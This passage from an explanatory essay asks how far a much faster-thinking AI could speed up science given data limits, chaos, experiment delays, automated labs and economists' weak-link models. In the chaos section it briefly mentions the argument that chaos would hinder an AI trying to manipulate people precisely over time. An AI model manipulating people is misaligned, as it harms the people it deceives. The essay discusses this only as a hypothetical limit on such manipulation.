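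So the archives did contain an answer that nobody had been able to extract, as the strong version predicts, but filling them took half a century of experiments. Nobody has built the self-assembling machines. Their designer would also need to know how proteins move, stick to one another and behave in a crowded solution, and the archives have much less data on these than on protein shapes.

Hurricane forecasting gives a rough measure of how much a better thinker can gain from similar data. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from records of past weather. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, November 2026). In the 2026 season up to 6 September, it predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30%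 at five days, and predicted their strength about as well (Michael Lowry, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, September 2026).

An extra day of warning matters a great deal to a city that has to evacuate, but the gain is only a day, and the model can't produce any forecast without fresh observations of the atmosphere.

### When two explanations fit the same data

Some questions stay open however well anyone thinks, because two hypotheses predict exactly the same data. This is underdetermination, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why thinking can't remove it. For two hypotheses A and B,

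odds of A against B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

where P(data | A) is the probability of getting those data if A is true. If A and B give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A thinker may still prefer A because it is simpler or fits better with other knowledge, but the data have not helped to decide.

Suppose that a survey records how much people exercise (X) and how well they sleep (Y). Both variables are standardised, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Exercise might improve sleep, or good sleep might lead people to exercise more:

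- X causes Y: Y = 0.6X + noise
- Y causes X: X = 0.6Y + noise

In both cases the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If everything follows a bell curve, the two models predict exactly the same survey results, so even a survey of a billion people couldn't tell them apart, however long anyone spent thinking about the results.

An experiment can tell the two models apart. If researchers get people to exercise one standard deviation more than average, their sleep scores rise by 0.6 on average under the first model and do not change under the second. Twenty people would almost always be enough, with ten assigned to exercise two standard deviations more than average and ten assigned to exercise two less. The expected gap in sleep score between the groups is 2.4 if exercise improves sleep and zero if it doesn't.

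If there is no gap, good sleep might cause exercise, or something else, such as a stressful job, might reduce both. Assigning people an amount of exercise gives the same result in either case, so the researchers would have to run another experiment in which they changed people's sleep.

Clever analysis can sometimes tell the two causal directions apart. If the noise does not follow a bell curve, they can leave different traces in the data, though using them to infer direction requires assuming there is no hidden cause. Knowing which event came first also helps. But such clues are often missing or misleading. For years, studies comparing women who took hormones after menopause with women who didn't suggested that the hormones protected the heart. A large American trial then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to hormones or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years, it found no such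 protection.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so starting points that differ by too little to measure lead to different futures. Weather simulations, for example, are good for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from the historical averages for that place. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would make even unlimited intelligence poor at some tasks.

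Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. An initial error of *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error passes some fixed size. To make the forecast last longer, someone has to start with a smaller error:

| Extra days of useful forecast | How much finer the measurements must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times |
| 10 | 32 times |
| 20 | 1,024 times |
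| 40 | about 1 million times |

Predicting twenty more days ahead requires doubling the precision of the measurements ten more times, which makes them about a thousand times finer. Thinking faster doesn't change the numbers in this table. A better thinker can remove errors caused by a bad model or careless use of the readings, which is probably how the hurricane models gained their extra day, but the remaining error depends on the instruments.

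In real weather, finer measurements extend the forecast by less than the table shows. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out that small features of the atmosphere become unpredictable sooner than large ones. A thunderstorm can form and vanish within hours, while a large storm system lasts for days. Finer measurements mostly add information about smaller features, and that information goes out of date faster. In the usual theory of turbulence, each halving of the size of the smallest feature measured adds only about 63% as much forecast time as the halving before it. If the first halving adds two days, all the later ones together add less than three and a half more, however many there are.

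Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed. They also argue that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely over a long period. One reader objected that confidence tricksters manipulate people without being able to predict their victims' every move.

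### Facts that no theory supplies

Some facts can't be derived from general laws because they could easily have been otherwise. Astronomers can work out the size of a distant planet from how much its star dims when the planet passes in front of it, because the laws they have tested on Earth apply there too. They could not use those laws to map the planet's islands. The local details of Salvatier's staircase, such as which way a particular board bends, are facts of the same kind.

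Undocumented data are a good example because they are entirely digital. A file of instrument readings might contain the four bytes 66, 40, 0 and 0. They mean 42 in one common format for decimal numbers, but 1,109,917,696 as a whole number, or 10,306 if the machine stores its bytes in the opposite order. A clever reader with a long enough file could probably tell which is right, because real readings tend to change smoothly. But 42 could still be a temperature, a percentage or a pressure, and the file doesn't contain any private conversion table that the instrument's engineers may have used.

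People can decode more than one might expect. *Alien message contest solution* describes a contest, inspired by Yudkowsky's story, in which entrants had two weeks to make sense of an unexplained file and did it in two days. The file came from a short program that applied a simple rule repeatedly, so working out the rule was enough to explain the whole file, but instrument readings from a real machine also depend on choices its designers made for reasons of their own.

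Programmers who need to read an unknown file format usually run experiments as well as inspecting the file. If they have the software that produces it, they type in a known value, save, and see which bytes change. Each test takes seconds, so a fast thinker could do thousands of them.

### Planning without prediction

A planner can sometimes succeed without being able to predict what will happen. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that withstand any weather they are likely to get. The limits on forecasting may therefore hinder a machine trying to get something done much less than one trying to answer questions.

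Gwern makes a similar argument, but the essay responds to the claim that some problems need too much computing, rather than the claim that data are missing. Much of it shows how people get around problems that are impossibly hard in theory. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of cities can take an enormous amount of computing, but by 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1.9 million places within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Such methods can't supply measurements that nobody has taken. Gwern also notes that some of the barriers rest on unproven conjectures, such as the common belief that P does not equal NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check).

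Gwern's idea of changing the problem applies to missing data. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, so the owners put barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. The mathematician John von Neumann went further in a lecture around 1950. In the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, people would predict every stable process, and "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A small push can have large effects in a chaotic system, so someone who knows the system well can steer it with very little force. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without predicting its whole path.

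The player has to watch the ball and react every time, and soon loses control of it after looking away. A machine that steers a chaotic process likewise needs sensors and some means of acting on the process for as long as it steers. It also has to know how the process responds to a push, which people usually find out by pushing. Von Neumann was talking about the weather, which nobody can control even now, more than seventy years later.

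In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best forecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Some of the best forecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably weren't weighing vastly more factors than everyone else. People can usually keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, and a machine could keep track of thousands. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human prediction, but leaves open by how much.

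Even a modest improvement can matter if it helps repeatedly. Gwern calculates that a leading chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, at his peak, and would have had about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. A machine slightly better than its rivals at judging markets or battles could build up a large lead in the same way, as long as it had many chances to use that advantage and no single mistake ruined it.

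A planner can sometimes leave a question open by preparing for every answer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that works under all of them. Their example is GPS. General relativity predicts that clocks in orbit run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, and engineers gave the satellites two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without. They could launch before knowing whether the correction was needed, and measurements in orbit then showed that it was.

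Designing for all the plausible answers is a good way to stop one experiment from holding up a project, but it gets harder quickly as the number of open questions grows. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a design that works for all of them may be far heavier, slower or costlier than one that works for the right combination, or may not exist at all. The device can also fail if the true answer isn't among the planner's guesses.

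## If experiments cannot be hurried, how much faster does a fast thinker go?

According to the middle version of the fast-thinker argument, a machine would still need experiments, but so few that it would far outpace people. The size of its lead depends on how much research time is spent thinking, how much is spent waiting for results, and which of the two the machine can cut.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-year programme

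In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a computer's work faster does little good if the rest takes most of the time. In general, if a fraction *p* of a job's time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law. The speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes, because the rest of the job still takes the same time. The shopping trip in *If Anyone Builds It* is an example, with *p* = 2/3 and *s* = 10.

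Suppose a research programme takes people ten years. They spend four years thinking, which includes reading, designing tests and making sense of the results, and six years waiting for tests to finish. The tests have to run one after another, because each result determines what to test next.

A mind a million times faster than a human one would get through the four years of thinking in about two minutes. The waiting would still take six years, so the whole programme would go only 1.7 times faster. A mind ten times faster would finish in 6.4 years, so almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed.

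Needing fewer tests helps much more. If the machine chooses its tests so well that it needs only a fifth as many, the wait drops from 6 years to 1.2. If each test also takes half as long, the wait drops to 0.6 years.

| What changes | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Thought is ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
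| Thought is infinitely fast | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Also a fifth as many tests | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Also half the time per test | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 17 |

Once waiting takes up most of the time, the quality of thought matters more than its speed. Even infinitely fast thought would leave six years of waiting if the number of tests stayed the same. But people who think no faster than we do would finish in two years if they needed only a fifth as many tests. They would think for 0.8 years and wait for 1.2, assuming each test took as much thought as before.

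Thinking faster can still help indirectly, by letting the machine put more thought into each test. But this is useful only if the extra thought leads to better tests, and past some point it presumably doesn't.

Some projects involve much less thinking than this one. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman considers a project in which reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. Blekhman also includes institutional delays, such as peer review, where revisions can take years. People could shorten those delays by changing the institutions' rules, which they can't do with the time a cell culture takes to grow.

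### Luuk's simulation

The figure of a fifth as many tests is only an illustration. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu built a simple model of how much time a better thinker might save.

In the model, an agent chooses hypotheses to test from a pool. A fraction *r* of them are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. With probability β, the agent picks the most productive hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks one at random, which may also be productive. Luuk uses β as the measure of intelligence, from 0 (always guessing) to 1 (always choosing the best hypothesis). Every test takes the same time, whichever agent chooses it.

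The chance that an agent's next test is productive is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. Dividing one agent's chance by another's gives the speed-up from higher intelligence:

speed-up = (β_high + (1 − β_high)*r*) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)*r*)

Luuk gives a regular agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 95% of its tests and the regular one on 55%, so the speed-up is only 1.7. If one hypothesis in twenty is productive, the success rates are 90.5% and 14.5%, and the speed-up is 6.2. As productive hypotheses become rarer, guessing hardly ever works, and the speed-up approaches its ceiling of β_high/β_low, which is 9 for these two agents.

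In the full simulation, an agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Luuk ran it 100 times in each of six settings and recorded how long each agent took to make all the progress it could. In the easiest setting, where both agents began with 70% of the relevant knowledge and the pool contained no useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent was 1.8 times as fast as the regular one. Intelligence helped most in the setting that represents physical experiments, where the agents began with 10% of the knowledge and the pool contained nine useless hypotheses for every real one. The superintelligent agent was 8.9 times as fast there.

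| Average time to finish | Regular agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital setting (1 time unit per test) | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Physical setting (100 time units per test) | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

Intelligence gives almost the same advantage with digital tests as with physical ones, but physical tests take much longer. A regular agent running digital tests finishes about ten times sooner than an agent that chooses its tests perfectly but has to run them physically.

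Luuk also simulated delays for permission by making ten important hypotheses in the digital setting take twenty times as long to test. The superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the superintelligent agent had been wasting so little time that the new delays made up most of its total.

Luuk argues that these results pose a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to transform the world within days or weeks. If productive hypotheses are easy to find, intelligence adds little, because a regular agent would soon find them too. Intelligence helps most when there are many hypotheses to test and few are productive, but in physical domains each test is slow.

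For example, in two otherwise identical settings, adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 times to 7.5 times. But its time barely changed, from 12 tests to 13, while the regular agent's rose from 22 to 98. Luuk accepts that digital domains can escape the dilemma, since an agent there can have a huge number of hypotheses and still test them quickly.

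The dilemma is a good argument against a transformation in days, but a much weaker one against the middle version. If one time unit is a day, the regular agent in the physical setting takes 24 years and the superintelligent one takes 2.7. That is much slower than a transformation in days, but a country whose rival finished 21 years earlier would certainly have fallen behind.

Some of the results also follow from Luuk's assumptions. The gap between the physical and digital settings is about a hundredfold mainly because he made physical tests a hundred times slower and gave no agent a way to speed them up. He calls this fixed test time the model's strongest structural commitment, and defends it by arguing that a quicker method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to test at the old speed. That may be true of the first test, but he concedes that later tests could then be much faster, and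 the simulation leaves this out.

The ceiling comes from Luuk's definition of β as a probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as good as one that starts at 0.1. When Luuk tried a "naive" agent with a β of 0.009, the superintelligent agent was up to 55 times as fast. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so the real ceiling could be far above 9 or well below it.

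The agents also make little use of what they learn. Confirming a hypothesis lets an agent test others that depend on it, but doesn't make the agent better at choosing among them. A chemist who works out why one compound is poisonous can rule out its relatives without testing each one, and a better thinker would presumably do this more often. Luuk acknowledges that the model doesn't let agents reuse earlier results in this way. Other assumptions favour the superintelligent agent, which is simply assumed to identify the best untested hypothesis nine times out of ten. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, and it shows clearly how an agent can have a large advantage and still face a long wait, but it can't be used to estimate how large the advantage or how long the wait would be.

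### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimated the speedup for biology as a whole in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would make progress at least ten times faster, so that the next 50 to 100 years of advances would take 5 to 10 years.

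Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the way economists think about labour or land. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that is short of something else may gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware work at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
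- **Data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will get round the speed of light.

He expects that intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around many of these limits, for example through a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals. He also thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine, because the same limits will restrict what the extra intelligence can achieve.

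He argues for a tenfold speed-up on the grounds that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure living things or to change them precisely. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. If ten times as many programmes run side by side, the field makes ten times as many discoveries a year, even though each one takes as long as before.

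Amodei also argues that people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers adapted from a bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known about the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Slow thinking was only part of the reason it took 25 years to get from the discovery of CRISPR to a way of directing its cuts. In 1987 Japanese researchers found odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA and had no idea what they did. In 2005 three groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. A machine that read everything might have noticed this sooner, but only after other people had sequenced the viruses. Biologists then needed experiments to show that the system protects bacteria, which they did in 2007, and more experiments to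 show that they could direct its cuts, which they did in 2012.

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make a century of progress in one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which is about the same average rate. The two views are consistent if experiments and new equipment cause a fixed delay at the start, after which a huge number of parallel projects produce results together. A two-year delay would rule out a century of progress in one year but still leave eight years of a decade.

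Clinical trials are the most obvious delay. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. He expects that a drug that worked very well could get through in about a year, and his example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A faster designer could therefore have saved two days at most.

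In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which keeps the 2024 definition of powerful AI. He wrote that such AI could be only one or two years away, but could also take considerably longer. An economist has written the most detailed reply to his tenfold estimate.

### Weak links

Economists call a task that holds back everything around it a weak link. Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993 and named his model after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger. These rubber seals failed in the cold in 1986 and destroyed the shuttle, and improving its other parts would not have saved it.

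Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies this to Amodei's question, treating research as a collection of tasks divided between people and machines. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones gave the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people had known of. Suggesting a material is usually the beginning of the research, because someone still has to find out whether it is useful.

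Jones mostly combines the tasks using a harmonic mean, an average in which the smallest values count most. Amdahl's law uses the same kind of average. Jones and a colleague had earlier studied hundreds of fields and found that a harmonic mean fits the typical one fairly well, although they compared the contributions of different people, not of people and machines.

Equipment and other non-labour costs make up about a third of research spending. If the machines became infinitely productive while people carried on with their own tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, because a third of the work no longer takes any time. The other factor of 1.5 comes from spending the money this saves on the remaining tasks.

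To get much further, AI has to take over tasks that people do now. If ρ is the share of those tasks that people keep, the greatest possible speed-up is (3/(2ρ))²:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Even infinitely productive machines would therefore not bring a tenfold speed-up until AI took over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. If the machines were only ten times as productive as today's, AI would have to take over about 80%.

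Amodei could accept all of this, because his virtual biologists do nearly everything that human ones do, including running experiments through robots or human assistants. The disagreement is then about how soon AI could take over that much of the work. Jones also favors AI in his largest estimates by assuming that microscopes, centrifuges and every other research machine become infinitely productive too. His model measures progress per dollar and sets no minimum time for any task. More money can pay for more cell cultures, but it won't make any of them grow faster, so a speed-up of 225 could not apply to a long series of tests that must run in order.

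Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the idea of weak links to the whole economy. Suppose that tasks making up a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1/2, this is exactly the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti's own preferred value for σ is 0.3. With that value, even infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise the total by less than a fifth.

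History gives some support to small numbers like these. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person has still grown at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, long-run growth depends heavily on how fast automation spreads. If it continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinity is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real, but it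 shows that weak links slow an explosion only while they last.

GDP is also a poor measure of who is ahead. A country with infinitely productive software might be only 2% richer than its rivals and still be able to break into all their computers. Charles Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. Building something requires every link to hold, so an attacker only has to break one.

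Other writers think the weak links will stop limiting growth sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the economist Dominic Coey objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas in practice companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever was holding them back. He adds that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.

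Coey's objection about aiming research is strongest where the weak link is a person, since a robot may be able to take over. It is weaker where the weak link is a slow natural process, because automating the surrounding work doesn't make the process faster.

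## Can experiments be made fewer, faster or parallel?

If nobody can hurry a cell culture, a fast thinker who wants answers sooner has to need fewer cultures, find a quicker substitute or grow many of them at once. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to save time on experiments:

1. Think harder about what people have already observed, so that the test is unnecessary.
2. Find a quicker test that is about as reliable.
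3. Run many quick, rough tests at the same time.
4. Test several things in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards.
5. Build equipment that does the experiments faster.
6. Build something that works whichever hypothesis is true.

Michael Anissimov had given a shorter list in *Think Twice*, his 2013 reply to Kelly. He argued that a machine could run experiments faster, get more out of each one, run them in parallel and choose the most useful ones first. He thought a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. That ratio is a guess, and neither list comes with measurements, so the best evidence comes from actual attempts to use these methods.

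### Practising in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots that learn to move in a simulator as an example of thinking instead of testing. One such robot is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. Its controller learned by trial and error in simulation, completing weeks of simulated flying in about an hour on a desktop computer. In results reported in 2023, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real course.

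Swift still needed some real flights. The researchers recorded how the drone's movements and camera readings differed from the simulated ones, and used the differences to correct the simulator. Swift also hadn't learned in simulation to carry on after a crash, as human pilots often can, and a change in the lighting could disrupt its vision.

In 2018, OpenAI trained a mechanical hand in simulation to turn a block to a requested position, then measured how much worse it performed in the real world. The simulated hand typically made 50 successful turns in a row, when the researchers stopped counting, while the real hand typically made 13. The researchers had randomly varied the friction, weights and other conditions during training so that the hand would learn to cope with many different environments. A hand trained without this variation typically failed at the first turn.

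Anissimov accepts that someone has to check a simulation against reality, but points out that a mind can then reuse the checked parts as often as it likes. Engineers already do this with bridges, calculating the loads from laws that earlier experiments established instead of building trial bridges. This works as long as the calculation includes everything important. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had overlooked how wind could make such a slender deck twist.

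### Quicker tests

Medical researchers often look for an early sign of whether a treatment works. In the 1990s they found that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicted how soon the patient would fall ill. Trials of new HIV drugs could then measure the virus after a few months, instead of waiting for people to develop AIDS or die.

Other early signs have been fatally misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. A heart monitor can show within days whether a drug suppresses them. Two of the drugs did, but they also raised the death rate. In an American trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of them died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

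A better thinker might have foreseen the danger, but doctors could confirm it only with the slow test. A quick test saves time only after researchers have checked it against a slow one, but they can then use it many times.

Changing the goal can also shorten the work. Kelly had argued that no amount of thought would reveal how a cell ages. Anissimov replied that people might not need to know, because a treatment that repaired damage faster than it built up could be enough. Researchers could then skip many experiments on the causes of ageing. They would still have to test whether the repairs lengthened life, and even a mouse usually lives for two or three years.

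### Many tests at once

The agents in Luuk's simulation tested one hypothesis at a time, but real laboratories can often test many in parallel. Anissimov describes a drug-screening machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He imagines warehouses full of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments at the same time.

How much time parallel testing saves depends on whether each result is needed to choose the next test. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 doses and wants to find the lowest one that works. The chemist knows that the highest dose works and that if one dose works, every higher dose does too. Each test takes a week.

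The chemist can use the fewest tests by trying the middle dose, discarding half the range, and repeating, which takes ten tests over ten weeks. Finishing in two weeks takes 62 tests. The chemist tests 31 evenly spaced doses in the first week, which narrows the answer to a block of 32, and then tests 31 doses from that block in the second. To finish in one week, the chemist has to test all 1,023 doses below the highest at once.

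| Rounds | Tests at the same time | Tests in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 week |

Going from ten rounds to two saves eight weeks and takes only 52 more tests, while going from two rounds to one saves a single week and takes another 961. A modest amount of equipment therefore provides most of the benefit. The two-week plan doesn't take much intelligence either, since any human laboratory with 31 test stations can use it. Parallel testing will put an AI ahead of people only if it has more equipment than they do, or is better at choosing the tests and interpreting the results.

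The Human Genome Project was well suited to parallel work, because researchers could read one stretch of DNA without waiting for the others. By the middle of 2000, twenty centres in six countries were reading a combined total of more than a thousand letters of DNA a second, day and night. They produced most of the draft announced that June in the fifteen months or so before the announcement, and much of the work between then and 2003 was closing gaps and correcting errors. Yudkowsky and Soares place the rush of sequencing later, in the project's final two years.

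Even in 2003, about 8% of the human genome was missing from the sequence. Much of the missing part consisted of long repeated stretches, and the machines read DNA in pieces too short to show where each repeat belonged. More machines of the same kind would not have solved this problem. Researchers published a complete sequence in 2022, using newer machines that read much longer pieces.

Running many tests at once can also make up for rough measurements. Suppose a week-long test measures something to within 1%, and a day-long test only to within 10%. If the errors are random, the average of 100 day-long tests is as accurate as one week-long test, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. With enough equipment, the day-long tests can all be done in one day instead of seven. But averaging can't remove an error that all the tests share. If every day-long test reads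 5% too high, their average will also be 5% too high, however many are run.

Parallel testing is hardest when each result suggests a different next step. If each test has ten possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for its own follow-up, running all five rounds of a project at once takes 11,111 tests instead of five. A better thinker could leave out the tests that follow from unlikely outcomes, but sometimes nobody can list the possible tests beforehand. The researchers who first noticed CRISPR's repeats could not have scheduled the later gene-editing experiments, because they didn't yet know that the CRISPR system cuts DNA.

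### Combined tests and designs for several answers

In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed a way to screen army recruits for syphilis with fewer tests. A laboratory mixes blood from ten people and tests the mixture, then retests the ten individually if the result is positive. If 1% of people are infected, this takes about 20 tests per 100 people. If 20% are infected, almost nine mixtures in ten test positive. The total then rises to about 99 tests per 100 people, which saves almost nothing, and most people have to wait for a second test.

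Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a more ambitious combination, in which an AI orders a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one by one. The AI would wait for only one delivery. But the drugs might poison the bacterium or interfere with one another, and someone would have to separate them before testing what each one did.

Flu vaccines are an example of a design that covers several possibilities. Around February, experts choose the strains for the next northern winter's vaccine, months before they can know which will spread most, so each vaccine is designed to protect against at least three. Adding strains helps only if one of them is close to the strain that arrives. In the winter of 2014–15, the main strain in the United States had changed since the experts made their choice, and the vaccine cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu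 by only about 19%.

### Laboratories run by AI

Automated laboratories combine several of the six methods, and AI systems now direct some of these laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks's robotic laboratory in Boston. They aimed to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

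GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate holding four copies of 78 mixtures. Robots filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next plates. In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more of it per litre.

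Six waits of 20 hours add up to five days. Some rounds were too big to run in one batch, so the real total was longer, but the chemistry probably took up only a small part of the six months. Much of the other work was practical. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40%, so the staff diluted some ingredients and changed others that were forming solids. They bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and later improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The last three rounds took two months. A faster thinker with better robots could have sped up this project a lot before the speed of the reaction became the limit.

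The project also shows the risk of changing many things at once. Before the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, fuller results and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped, but the improved DNA and extract had arrived at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Mixtures containing a cheap ingredient called spermidine typically produced almost twice as much protein as those without it, but they also differed in other ways. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's explanation plausible but say it needs further experiments.

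The small wells were also an imperfect substitute for the test tubes used to set the earlier record. Less oxygen reaches the liquid in a well, and the cheapest mixture made about ten times as much protein per litre in tubes. Of the six best mixtures, the one with the highest yield in the wells came fifth in the tubes. Noise in the well readings may explain part of this, but testing more copies of each mixture would not have corrected for the missing oxygen.

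One of the winning mixtures produced clearly visible amounts of only six of twelve other proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the record applies to one protein and one production system, and that the work needed experienced people to handle ingredients and improve procedures. Still, the result is an improvement on a problem that specialists had worked on for years.

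The achievements of other automated laboratories have been harder to establish. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to make materials that software has predicted. According to Chemistry World, its team reported in 2023 that over 17 days the lab carried out 21 experiments a day and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements can share positions, and about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The researchers also found that software could not yet reliably identify a material from its X-ray pattern.

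About two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After rechecking the X-ray patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. It took about two years to settle what less than three weeks of experiments had produced.

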